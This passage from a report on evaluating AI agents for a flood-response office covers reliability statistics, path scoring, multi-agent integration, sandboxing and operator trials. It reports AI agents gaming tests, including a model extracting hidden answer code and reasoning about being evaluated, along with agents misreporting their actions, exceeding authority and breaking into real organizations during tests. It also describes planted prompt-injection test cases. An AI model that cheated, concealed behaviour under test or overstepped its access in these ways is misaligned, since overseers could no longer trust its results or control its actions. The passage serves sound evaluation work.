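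Even then the agent will not behave identically each time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turned off deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words wherever the developers allowed it. They still ran each task five times, because tiny numerical differences can change the output. In an agent, a small early difference can grow because each step affects the next.

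Running each of the 240 cases five times gives 1,200 runs. For each run, the office should log every message the agent read, every tool call with its arguments and reply, every change to memory, and the final proposal. Richard and colleagues recommend also recording the source and time of any information the agent looked up itself. If two runs of the same case end differently, the office can use the log to tell whether the agent read different information or acted differently on the same information.

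### Scoring the result and the path

The result is usually the easier part to score. In Thinkingbox, a program inspects the databases after each attempt and passes it only if every required condition holds and nothing else has changed, such as another person's record. The agent can take any route to that state. Li, Ko and colleagues found that many failed attempts had made valid changes and ended without an error message, so the absence of an error is poor evidence of success.

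An agent can also reach the correct result while breaking policy or misreporting what it did. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs that had succeeded on *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents. A judge model checked, among other things, whether the agent had obeyed the company's policy, described it accurately and done what it claimed to have done. Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one check, depending on the model and the kind of task. When only runs that passed every check were counted, Mistral Large 3's success rate on the retail tasks fell from 68% to 16% and Kimi K2 Thinking's fell from 61% to 27%, which put Kimi K2 Thinking ahead.

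Those percentages may be too high. Cao and colleagues confirmed about 95% of the violations they reviewed by hand, but their counts imply that they used all 50 of the benchmark's airline tasks, including 24 that Rabanser and colleagues excluded because an earlier audit had found errors in them. The checks also give a misquoted rule the same weight as an unauthorized refund. The useful finding for the flood office is that scoring the path can change which agent looks better.

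The table lists the main errors that path scoring can catch, with different behaviour that should still pass.

| Error | In the flood test | What should still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Counts free pumps from an old report instead of the register | Uses the depot's live list, which has the same data |
| Wrong argument | Holds pump 14 when its plan needs pump 4 | Holds pump 6, which is identical and just as close |
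| Wrong order | Holds a pump, then checks whether a hospital reserved it | Reads the map before or after that check |
| Exceeding authority | Cancels another agency's hold to free a boat | Asks the duty officer to request the boat |
| Failure to ask | Picks one of two conflicting addresses for the care home | Finds the correct address in the register |
| Failure to stop | Places more holds after the officer cancels the request | Releases the holds it had already placed |

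The strictest path scoring would fail most of the entries in the right-hand column. In *T1-Bench* (2026), a conversation passes only if the agent makes every tool call in the reference solution, with every parameter, and gets exactly the same outputs. This method is easy to automate and suits tasks with one correct procedure, but *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) criticizes relying on a single reference path because this penalizes valid alternatives. Cao and colleagues found a similar fault in *τ-bench*, where the written criteria for some tasks accepted an alternative solution but the database comparison failed it for making any change to the database.

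Other methods are less strict. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports the choice of tools, their arguments and their order separately from the final answer, so developers can see where a path went wrong. In *Choosing Before Acting* (2026), the judge model's instructions describe the reference path as one solution and "not as the only valid solution". This leaves much of the assessment to the judge model, and judge models have weaknesses on long trajectories.

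The flood office can avoid most of these problems by writing rules that every path must follow instead of prescribing a single path. "A reservation check must come before any hold" and "no new holds after a cancellation" allow thousands of paths, and a program can check both rules from the log. Richard and colleagues consider such rules especially useful for agents whose wording varies from run to run. Deciding whether the agent should have asked a question usually requires a person or a judge model. A run should pass only if both the result and the path are acceptable, but the office should report the two separately, since a wrong allocation and a skipped check need different fixes.

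### Degraded and misleading information

The office can then alter some of the cases and compare the agent's results on the altered and original versions. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as the success rate under altered conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. An agent that succeeds in 80% of normal runs and 72% of runs with faults scores 0.90.

One study tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. In one test, each tool call had a 20% chance of failing. A second test changed field names and data formats, and a third reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Most models coped well with the faults and new formats, but many were sensitive to rewording. The office should therefore have several officers phrase the same request in their own words.

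The good results on faults may not carry over to floods. An agent can usually tell that a request has timed out, but it gets no such sign when a river gauge has been stuck since midnight and still reports a plausible level. The office needs test cases with this kind of silent failure, where a good agent would notice that the gauge disagrees with the messages.

Misleading content needs separate test cases, because Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left out attacks. One case might contain a false report that the school is empty, and another a message with hidden instructions for the agent. Each needs to be paired with a case in which a similar-looking message is true and legitimate. Otherwise, an agent could get a perfect score by ignoring every message it could not confirm, which would make it useless in a flood.

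### Interpretive Alignment Testing

An agent can also have accurate information but misunderstand what the officer wants. In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) proposes Interpretive Alignment Testing to check for this, as part of a framework for governing military AI agents.

A panel of operators first writes instructions in the language they would normally use, covering everything from redirecting surveillance to aborting a mission. For each instruction they record precisely what they mean. A "red team", whose job is to attack the system, then prepares manipulated contexts with false intelligence, faked sensor data or hidden instructions. The agent receives every instruction in a clean and a manipulated context. Evaluators infer its interpretation from its actions and, where they can see it, its written reasoning. They calculate

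score = 1 − average distance between intended and actual meaning,

where a distance of 0 means the same meaning and 1 a completely different one. The agency buying the system sets a minimum score, and a system below it does not get approval.

The test is only a proposal. Sahoo reports no trial with a real agent, and the paper's one worked example, a mission with eight surveillance drones, is invented. Sahoo also does not define how to measure the distance between two meanings, which is the hardest part of the test, and lists this as a limitation.

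The flood office could fill that gap with pass/fail items. Suppose an officer writes "look after the care home first", and the experts break the intended meaning into four conditions, including keeping a boat in reserve. In the clean context, the agent meets all four, so the distance is 0. The manipulated context contains a planted message that the care home needs every boat, and the agent gives up the reserve. It fails one of the four conditions, so the distance is 0.25.

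Some failures would still be hard to classify. An agent might understand the instruction but send its boats to the school because it believed a planted message falsely saying that the care home's residents had already left. The score counts this as a misinterpretation, although the remedy is better checking of sources rather than clearer instructions.

Averaging scores across contexts can also hide serious errors. Suppose the agent correctly interprets 40 instructions in the clean context but completely misreads eight of them in the manipulated one. Its score is 1 − 8/80, or 0.90, across all 80 results, but 0.80 in the manipulated context alone, and one of the eight misread instructions could be an order to stop. The office should report the contexts separately and treat a misread order to stop as a critical error whatever the average.

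### Changed objectives and accumulated memory

Instructions change during a flood. Richard and colleagues cite tests in which agents with high success rates were slow to adapt when the user's goal changed halfway through, or repeated a lot of work. An agent can also have the opposite fault and change its priorities when nobody asked it to. This can look like a sensible response to new information, and no standard criterion distinguishes the two.

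Test writers control the new information an agent receives, so they can run one version of a case in which a message justifies changing the plan and another in which the message is irrelevant. A good agent changes its plan only in the first version.

Sahoo also proposes a measure for corrections, again untested:

correction ratio = actual change in behaviour ÷ intended change.

The minimum ratio is 0.9 for large corrections, such as aborting a mission, and 0.6 for moderate ones. If the officer tells the flood agent to move four pumps west, and it acknowledges the order but moves only two, the ratio is 0.5 and the agent fails. The measure is useful because it ignores the acknowledgement. But if the office only counts pumps, an agent that moves the wrong four gets a perfect score, so the office still needs the path rules to check which ones it moved.

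Richard and colleagues also describe state fuzzing, in which testers measure the effect of accumulated memory by varying its contents while keeping the tools and environment constant. The flood office could run 20 cases with an empty memory, with the memory of an agent that has worked for a month, and with that same memory plus one false note, such as "the hospital no longer reserves pumps". Differences between the results would show how the memory affects the agent.

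The office should then correct the false note and run the cases again, because the agent may have copied the claim into a summary or based a later conclusion on it, and correcting the original note would not change either. Agents may also store their own guesses with observed facts without labeling them as guesses. An agent that once inferred that Mill Bridge closes at a certain river level might treat that guess as an official rule months later.

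### Success in repeated runs

If runs are independent and each has a 90% chance of success, an agent has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. *τ-bench* introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works, but not a duty officer who gets one proposal and has to act on it.

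The office can estimate pass^k from its repeated runs. If the agent succeeds in four of five runs of a case, four of the ten possible groups of three runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 for that case is 0.40. The office then averages the estimates over all cases.

The agent's chance of succeeding eight times in a row on a case depends heavily on how its failures are distributed across cases. If it has a 90% chance of success on every case, its chance of eight successes in a row is 43%. If it always succeeds on 216 of the 240 cases and always fails on the other 24, its average success rate is still 90%, but its chance of eight successes in a row on a randomly chosen case rises to 90%.

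Li, Ko and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and got all 20 right on 47.5% of tasks. If every task had been equally difficult for it, that second figure would have been only about 0.03%, so its failures were concentrated in particular tasks. Kimi K3 succeeded in 57.4% of attempts, only nine points lower, but got all 20 right on just 17.6% of tasks.

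The pattern of an agent's failures matters for the authorization decision. If the flood agent always fails in dam-release cases, the office can exclude those cases from its operating envelope. If it fails one time in ten in every type of case, excluding some types will not make it more reliable.

Repeated runs do less to improve the estimate of average performance. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty:

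variance of the average = (variance between cases + run-to-run variance ÷ runs per case) ÷ number of cases.

Suppose the average success rate is 80%, the variance between cases is 0.09 and the run-to-run variance is 0.07. With one run of each of 240 independent cases, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points. Five runs of each case reduce it to 2.1, but no number of runs can bring it below 1.9, because the office would still have tested only those 240 situations. Running 480 cases once each would give 1.8. New cases take far more expert time than new runs, but the office needs them to learn how the agent will do in new situations.

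### What a test without critical errors shows

Even if the agent makes no critical error in 240 cases, its true error rate could be above zero, and the office needs to know how high it could plausibly be.

If the agent makes a critical error with probability p in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in 240 cases is (1 − p)²⁴⁰. This chance falls as p rises. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which it reaches 5%:

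(1 − p)²⁴⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/240) ≈ 0.0124, or about 1.2%.

A higher error rate would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. When the error rate p is small, a shortcut called the rule of three is to divide 3 by the number of cases. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p. Here it gives 3 ÷ 240, or 1.25%.

An agent with a critical error rate at the 1.2% limit would make about 25 critical errors if it made 2,000 decisions a year. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the office would need almost 3,000 independent cases without a critical error. Running the same 240 cases five times does not give the office 1,200 independent cases.

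The 240 cases aren't independent either, because they come from 12 exercises of 20 cases each. An agent that misunderstands the map for one exercise may get several of that exercise's cases wrong. The intra-exercise correlation measures how alike the results within an exercise are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different exercises, and 1 if all 20 are always the same.

Correlation makes an average less certain. With m cases per exercise and a correlation of r, each case contributes its own variance plus its covariance with m − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the average by

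design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r.

With 20 cases and a correlation of 0.2, this is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 240 cases therefore carry about as much information as 240 ÷ 4.8 = 50 independent ones. Putting 50 into the earlier formula gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%.

| Correlation within an exercise | Design effect | Effective number of cases | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 240 | 1.2% |
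| 0.05 | 1.95 | 123 | 2.4% |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 50 | 5.8% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 23 | 12.3% |
| 1 | 20 | 12 | 22.1% |

The last step is an approximation because the design effect describes the variance of an average, and the office is using it in a formula for independent cases with no errors. A test with no critical errors also can't show how such errors cluster, so the office has to assume a correlation, perhaps based on how failures on ordinary rubric items cluster. It should show the limit for several values of that correlation.

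Only the 60 held-out cases should count as new to the agent, because developers have worked on nine of the 12 exercises. With the same correlation of 0.2, those 60 cases are equivalent to 12.5 independent cases, and the upper limit is about 21%. The most efficient way to lower this limit is to spread the cases over more exercises. If the office could take five cases from each of 48 unseen exercises, the limit for 240 cases would be about 2.2% instead of 5.8%.

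### Agents that game or recognize the test

All these calculations assume that a success is real. In June 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported on GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026), which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes as its new flagship. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day.

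The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends on how such attempts are counted.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
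| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting the attempts as failures probably understates what the model could do if it worked honestly, and counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do.

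The choice could also determine whether the flood agent passes. Suppose that in 240 runs it solves the task in 200, fails in 20, and in the other 20 finds the answer in a file that the testers forgot to remove. Its score is 83% if those 20 count as failures, 91% if the office discards them, and 92% if they count as successes. If the minimum is 90%, the agent fails only under the first rule. That rule makes sense for a decision to deploy, because the file will not exist in a real flood. The office should set the rule in advance, publish all three figures, and rerun the 20 cases with the file removed.

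An agent may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it would in service. METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no figure for how often this happened and does not show that it changed the model's behaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was so easy to see. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to hide the misbehaviour, and says that ruling this out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

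A flood office will not have that access and, unlike METR, may not be able to read the model's full reasoning, but it can still check whether the agent behaves differently when a case looks like a test. Many test cases contain clues, such as dates in the past, a depot telephone that nobody answers, or "test" in a file name. The office can run 60 cases with the clues, then again with as many as possible removed. If the agent skips the reservation check twice with the clues and nine times without them, its good behaviour probably depends on recognizing the test. Equal results would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, since the agent might recognize both versions as tests. After deployment, the office can compare test logs with service logs in the same way.

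### Comparing the agent with people

The officers' decisions in the original exercises are a poor standard for judging the agent, because the officers had different information and powers. A fair comparison needs new answers from officers who are given the same version of each case as the agent, with the same powers, response form and time limit. Officers who took part in an exercise already know how it ended, so a small district may have to borrow officers from neighbouring districts.

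Both sides should also get the same number of attempts. If the office takes the best of five runs from the agent, it has to take the best of five officers too. Developers will have spent weeks adjusting the agent to the format of the cases, so the officers should get to practise on the released cases.

Testing the agent and the officers under equal conditions shows how well each uses the same information, but it does not reproduce the present service, in which an officer can phone the depot and may leave a message unopened for half an hour. To learn what the district would gain, the office needs a second comparison in which the officers work as they normally do. An agent that does worse than the officers under equal conditions might do better in this second comparison just because it reads every message on arrival.

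Small samples limit both comparisons. Suppose one officer answers each of the 60 held-out cases, and the agent gives an acceptable answer in 48 and the officers in 42. Because the agent and the officers answered the same cases, the useful figures are the 14 cases where only the agent's answer was acceptable and the 8 where only the officer's was. The agent's lead is 10 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about 15 points either way, and clustering would widen that margin. The office could not conclude that the agent is better. It could learn more from reading the eight cases that only the officers got right, especially if the agent made a critical error in any of them.

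In service, an officer will review the agent's proposals, so it also matters how well its mistakes can be spotted. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agents on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each agent gave an answer and stated its confidence. The researchers looked for the rule that would send the fewest answers to a clinician while bringing overall accuracy to a target, then tested it unchanged on new cases. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

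## Testing the assembled system and its operators

The assembled system may do much worse than its individual agents, even if the flood, weather and transport agents each succeed in 95% of their cases when the office tests them separately.

Engineers normally rely on a part's test results after building it into a larger system. According to Richard and colleagues, this works only if the part behaves in the system much as it did alone and the connections between parts are known. In ordinary software, a designer specifies each connection in advance, so testers can check it. Agents connect through text that one writes during the run and another interprets, so nobody knows beforehand exactly what it will contain.

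### Why sound parts can make a failing whole

Agents' outputs can conflict even when each is valid. Richard and colleagues give the example of a military planning system in which separate agents handle supply, strikes and intelligence collection. Each produces a sound plan, but the plans assume different positions and timetables for the same forces. In the flood system, the weather and transport agents would each pass when tested alone, even if the weather agent expected the river to peak at 18:00 and the transport agent scheduled road closures from an older forecast of a 21:00 peak.

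Errors can also sound more certain as agents pass them on. The highways department writes that engineers will inspect Mill Bridge. The transport agent reports "Mill Bridge open, inspection pending", and the flood agent tells the officer that the eastern route is "confirmed open". *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case in which agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier evidence had any substance. Letting agents criticize one another's answers may not prevent such errors. In another case from the same paper, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. These are single cases, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

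If all the agents use the same model, they may misread the same message in the same way. This matters most when one agent is supposed to check another. Suppose two checks each catch 60% of errors. If their misses are independent, 16% of errors (0.4 × 0.4) get past both. If they miss the same errors, the second check catches nothing new and 40% get past.

Introducing agents also changes people's work. A duty officer who telephoned the depot and the highways department could check each one's account against the other's. Once agents do the coordinating, those calls stop, and people may not notice that they have lost a check. Richard and colleagues also review research on automation in which operators did better at routine work and often had less to do, but were slower to notice a failure and worse at recovering from it.

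Attackers can also exploit combinations of models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) had one pair of models produce a harmful result in 43% of attempts, although neither model alone did so in more than about 3%. The attacker chose the combination deliberately, so the experiment does not indicate how often cooperating agents fail by accident.

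### A list of known failures

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) analysed records of 150 runs and identified 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail. Their human annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88. The resulting dataset covers more than 1,600 runs from seven software frameworks.

The 14 failure modes fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor verification of the result. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) links these groups to checks an organization can make on the instructions and roles it gives each agent, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for accepting their joint output.

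The list is more useful to the flood office than the frequencies, because the systems ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are now well out of date. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list to newer models doing diagnostic investigations. Incorrect verification, in which an agent accepts a wrong output as right, best separated failed runs from successful ones. It appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Part of this difference probably follows from the definition, since an agent in a run that ends with a wrong answer has usually accepted that answer at some check.

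The list also assumes that the agents share a workspace and a coordinator. If the highways department owns the transport agent, that agent has private information and serves its own employer's interests. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that some failures on the list, such as losing the conversation history, do not arise in the same form between separately owned agents, and that other failures arise only between such agents. The office would need test cases in which the transport agent has information about a closure but no permission to share the reason.

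### Isolating the test environment

The assembled system has to be tested with the kinds of interfaces it will have in service, and a mistake could reach people outside the test through them. Richard and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures in their own evaluation programmes in July 2026. According to an Anadolu Agency report that month, Anthropic's models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests.

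Even a flood test, which involves no attacks, could do harm if an agent sent a real hospital a message telling it to give up its pumps. The office should therefore connect the agents to copies of the register, mail system and map service, on a network with no route to the outside. Test accounts need passwords that do not work on the live systems. Before the first run, a tester should try to reach an outside address through every tool the agents can use, because telling an agent not to contact anyone does not prevent it from doing so. During the runs, somebody should watch for outgoing traffic and be able to shut everything down.

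### Integration with real interfaces

The test sequence begins by replacing the inputs that testers wrote with the messages the agents send one another. The formats, delays and size limits should match those in operational use, even though the underlying services are copies.

Suppose the system succeeds only when all three agents do their parts correctly, and each agent does so in 95% of cases. If their errors are independent, the system should succeed in about 86% of cases (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). Suppose that it actually succeeds in 187 of 240 cases, or 78%.

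Correlated errors cannot explain this gap. If each agent does as well as it did alone, the system must succeed between 85% and 95% of the time. The rate is 95% if all three agents always fail on the same cases, and 85% if no two ever do, because their failures then add up to 15%. A rate of 78% therefore points to agents doing worse on one another's messages, or to sound outputs that conflict. Chance could also account for some of the gap, especially since cases from the same exercise tend to succeed or fail together.

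A joint rate above 86% can also indicate a problem. The agents may be failing on the same cases, which would make them poor checks on one another.

To trace the gap, the office needs recordings of every message and tool reply. A tester reruns each failed case from the recording and replaces one agent's output with a correct version. For example, if the case succeeds with a corrected weather summary, the problem probably began there. If no single replacement helps, the outputs may conflict or there may be several errors. The tester needs to repeat each rerun a few times because the agents' outputs vary between runs. Richard and colleagues warn that a replay reproduces only the interactions the recording captured, so it can miss a fault caused by something else.

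The office would have expected about 34 failures but has 53. Suppose the tracing attributes 34 to mistakes the agents also make alone. Of the other 19, nine begin with a weather summary that left out a warning, so the weather agent needs a new summary format. Six begin with plans based on different forecasts, so all the agents need the same forecast version. Four begin with a route report that arrived after the flood agent had made its proposal, so the flood agent needs a rule about when to wait.

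### Seeded faults at handoffs

Integration tests reveal only the errors that happen to occur. Engineers have long inserted faults into other dependable systems on purpose to see whether those systems detect them. Richard and colleagues recommend doing this at the points where agents hand over work, using the list by Cemri and colleagues as a guide to what to cover. A tester can alter a correct message from a successful run or reinsert a mistake from an earlier failure.

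| Handoff | Seeded fault | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Weather agent to flood agent | A river level in feet, labelled as metres | The flood agent queries the impossible level |
| Transport agent to flood agent | "Inspection pending" becomes "open" | The flood agent finds the original highways message |
| Equipment register to flood agent | A confirmation for a hold that the register never saved | The flood agent reads the register again |
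| Flood agent to duty officer | A proposal that commits every boat | The officer notices that there is no reserve |
| Duty officer to the agents | A correction that reaches only one agent | The agents detect that their instructions differ |

For each fault, the office should record how many handoffs it crossed, what stopped it, and whether the wording became more certain along the way. A fault that the next agent catches is far less worrying than one that reaches the officer as a confirmed fact. Automatic format checks will catch a missing field or an impossible number, but not "open" in place of "inspection pending", because that message is still correctly formatted.

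The office also needs to include unaltered messages in these tests, as in the tests of a single agent. Agents that question correct messages almost as often as faulty ones would slow the response to a flood, and the officer would soon learn to ignore their questions.

### Varying the system's structure

The same agents can work together in several ways. Richard and colleagues cite two studies in which the choice of coordinating software affected the results about as much as the choice of model.

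*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares five arrangements. In the flood system, one agent could have all the tools. Three agents could work without communicating, with their results merged at the end. A coordinating agent could assign the work and check it, or the agents could exchange messages directly. The last arrangement combines a coordinator with direct messages. The cost of using several agents is

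overhead = (work done by the multi-agent system − work done by one agent) ÷ work done by one agent × 100%.

If one agent needs 40 steps and the three-agent system needs 100, the overhead is 150%. The office should always include the single-agent version in the comparison, since it has no handoffs and so can't make handoff errors. If it performs as well as the other arrangements, they are hard to justify.

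The office may also want to vary the models and the message format. Five arrangements, two choices of model and three formats make 30 combinations, but 15 well-chosen ones include every pair of settings. Testing only those 15 assumes that most faults depend on only one or two settings, which, as Richard and colleagues point out, nobody has validated for systems of agents.

Small differences in performance between arrangements of agents may be noise. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) demonstrated this in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* while testing a shared store of failed actions, meant to stop agents repeating one another's mistakes. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 customer-service tasks, with and without a mechanism that read the store. The store was empty on the first attempt at each task, so the two versions were equivalent on that attempt.

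Even so, the version without the mechanism succeeded on 21 tasks that the other version failed, while the version with it succeeded on 11 that the other failed, an apparent difference of 10 percentage points. When Kaliyev and Maryanskyy repeated the whole test, each version succeeded on 13 tasks that the other failed, so the difference was zero. Another comparison produced a statistically significant 18-point gap, but the repeat produced a 3-point gap in the opposite direction.

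The two runs together gave a difference of 5 points, with a 95% interval from −2 to +12. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compared the upper limit of 12 points with a table of ten published results from other systems, seven of which were smaller. This comparison does not establish that seven of ten recent coordination architectures report effects below run-to-run noise, although Richard and colleagues cite it as evidence for that claim. The noise estimate comes from one model on one benchmark, and in a small test on airline tasks the noise almost disappeared. The ten results come from eight papers that used other models and tasks, and one result measures the similarity of texts rather than success. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy call the table "not a verdict" on the systems in it.

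The flood office should adopt the study's procedure, which is to run the same arrangement twice, treat the difference as noise, and only then compare arrangements. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy calculate that detecting a 10-point improvement takes about 249 tasks if both versions attempt the same ones, and that detecting a 5-point improvement takes about 1,003. The office's 240 cases would therefore be slightly too few to detect a 10-point difference, even if they were all independent.

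Testers should run the repeats in separate sessions. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), teams of coding agents with identical settings sent an average of 31.4 messages per run in one session and 2.0 in another. Results varied this much between sessions when the agents were free to organize themselves, but agreed closely when the task set the order of work. A fixed order of work might therefore make the flood system easier to test but less flexible.

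The whole system needs testing again after any later change in the team. Richard and colleagues quote a warning by Reid and colleagues that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". If the office replaces the weather agent, for example, testing the new agent alone is not enough.

### Degraded communications

Floods damage telephone lines, masts and power supplies, so the next tests interrupt the links between the agents. In one test, the eastern depot stops reporting at 14:00. At 15:00, a good system tells the officer that its figures for the depot are an hour old, instead of presenting the last count of six free pumps as current.

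Testers should also delay messages, deliver some twice and change their order. They should test reconnection as thoroughly as the outage, because an hour of messages may arrive at once when the depot comes back online, and an old cancellation might follow a newer request. If the agents process the messages in the order they arrive, they could release pumps that a hospital now needs.

Another set of cases removes the weather agent completely. The flood agent might stop, continue with the last forecast and say so, or invent a forecast of its own. The office must decide in advance how long the last forecast remains usable. For each case, it should measure how quickly the officer learns of the problem and check whether the register is correct an hour after the links return.

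### Testing operators with the system

In the final test, duty officers use the system in a staffed exercise. The office needs to compare three conditions: officers alone, the system alone, and officers using the system. Comparing officers using the system with officers alone shows whether adopting it would help, and comparing them with the system alone shows what the officers add.

Suppose 78% of the system's proposals are sound. Officers will correct some of the faulty proposals and spoil some of the good ones, so

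final success rate = 0.78 × (1 − share of sound proposals spoiled) + 0.22 × share of faulty proposals corrected.

If officers spoil 5% of the sound proposals and correct 60% of the faulty ones, the final rate is about 87%. This is higher than the officers' own 70% but below the office's 90% minimum. If they correct only 10% of the faulty ones, the rate is 76%, and the system would do slightly better without review. Review by an officer is therefore not evidence of safety until someone has measured what officers correct.

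#### Assignment and grading

The office cannot let volunteers choose a condition, because officers who like the system might also be the quickest or the least experienced. Random assignment would balance such differences across hundreds of officers, but with only twelve, chance could easily put the best ones in the same group.

It is better for each officer to work under both conditions. The twelve officers could each handle ten cases alone and ten with the system, with six of them starting alone. Every case should appear equally often in both conditions, but no officer should see the same case twice. Officers who start with the system may pick up habits from it that they keep when they work alone. Comparing the two orders will reveal a large effect of this kind, though twelve people are too few to detect a small one.

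Graders should not know which condition produced a proposal. The system's proposals may be recognizably longer, tidier or full of message references, so a clerk can copy every proposal into the same short form and remove any mention of the system. Evaluators can check the blinding by asking the graders afterwards to guess the condition, and if most guesses are correct, the blinding has failed.

#### Time and workload

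Timing should start when the information arrives and stop when the officer releases a decision. A system that writes a proposal in 1 minute saves no time if the officer then spends 12 minutes checking it and could have made the decision alone in 10.

Officers can rate their workload after each session, but the office should also record an observable measure, such as how many telephone calls they miss. The exercise should include both busy and quiet periods. Richard and colleagues point out that a system that continuously produces recommendations sets the pace for its operators, who have the least time to intervene when events move fastest. An officer who reviews proposals carefully when four arrive in an hour may approve them almost without reading when 40 arrive.

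#### Planted errors

The office can test whether officers review proposals properly by planting faulty ones for which it knows the correct answer, such as one that sends no boat to the care home. Approval rates cannot show this, because they rise both when the system improves and when approval becomes a habit.

Officers who have just found three mistakes will look harder than officers who have seen 50 sound proposals in a row. Long runs of sound proposals are closer to what officers will see from a good system in service, so some of the planted errors should come late in such a run. The office should tell officers beforehand that the exercise may contain planted errors, without saying where, and explain them all afterwards.

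The office should count an error as caught only if the officer prevents the harmful action. An officer who says something looks odd but still approves the proposal has not caught the error. Officers' reasons for rejecting proposals are also worth recording, because an officer may reject a faulty proposal for an irrelevant reason and would then miss the same fault next time.

### What military trials have published

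The best-known recent trials of this kind are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), which began in 2025. In each two-week sprint, software teams build tools for one kind of battle-management decision and try them with military operators. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025) announced that the first sprint was complete.

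The second event, in July 2025, focused on choosing a weapon system for an identified target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, six companies and one military team first watched crews work unaided and then built their tools. The final demonstrations compared people working with and without the tools on speed, quantity and quality, which is close to the comparison the flood office needs. Researchers also collected data on workload and teamwork.

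The published results are less informative than the design. The tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people did, with about the same accuracy. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No operator could read 300 options in a battle, so the number of options is a poor measure of decision quality. A better measure would be how often the operator's final choice was sound.

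DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* adds details from a reporter who watched part of the event. An operator said the process took about ten minutes in the baseline run and much less with the tools. Developers often sat beside the operators during the 45-minute simulations and used their comments to improve the software. This is a sensible way to develop a tool, but it makes the results a poor guide to how the tool performs without its developers present. If the baseline run always came first, practice could also explain some of the speedup. One participant said the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognize a message.

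At the third event, in September 2025, people typically took about 19 minutes to develop courses of action, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid, according to *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026). The software took less than a minute, and the best tool reached 97%. But this compares the best of seven tools with typical human performance. The best tool will look better than the average one partly through luck, and the article gives neither the average tool's result nor the best crew's.

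The figures also compare software with people, rather than people using the software with people working without it. One operator told the Air Force that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. The one-minute figure does not include the time needed to finish such a plan. The official accounts of the second and third events omit how many operators took part, how the organizers assigned them, and whether graders knew which plans came from software. A controlled trial is still needed, and these results are a good reason to run one.

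Small Wars Journal (2026) describes its groups more clearly. Fourteen students did mission analysis by standard methods with minimal AI support, while two students built AI agents on a platform from the software company Palantir. A commander might well want to know whether two people with agents can replace fourteen. But with only one team on each side, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the agents from the skill of the two students or the difficulty of coordinating fourteen people.

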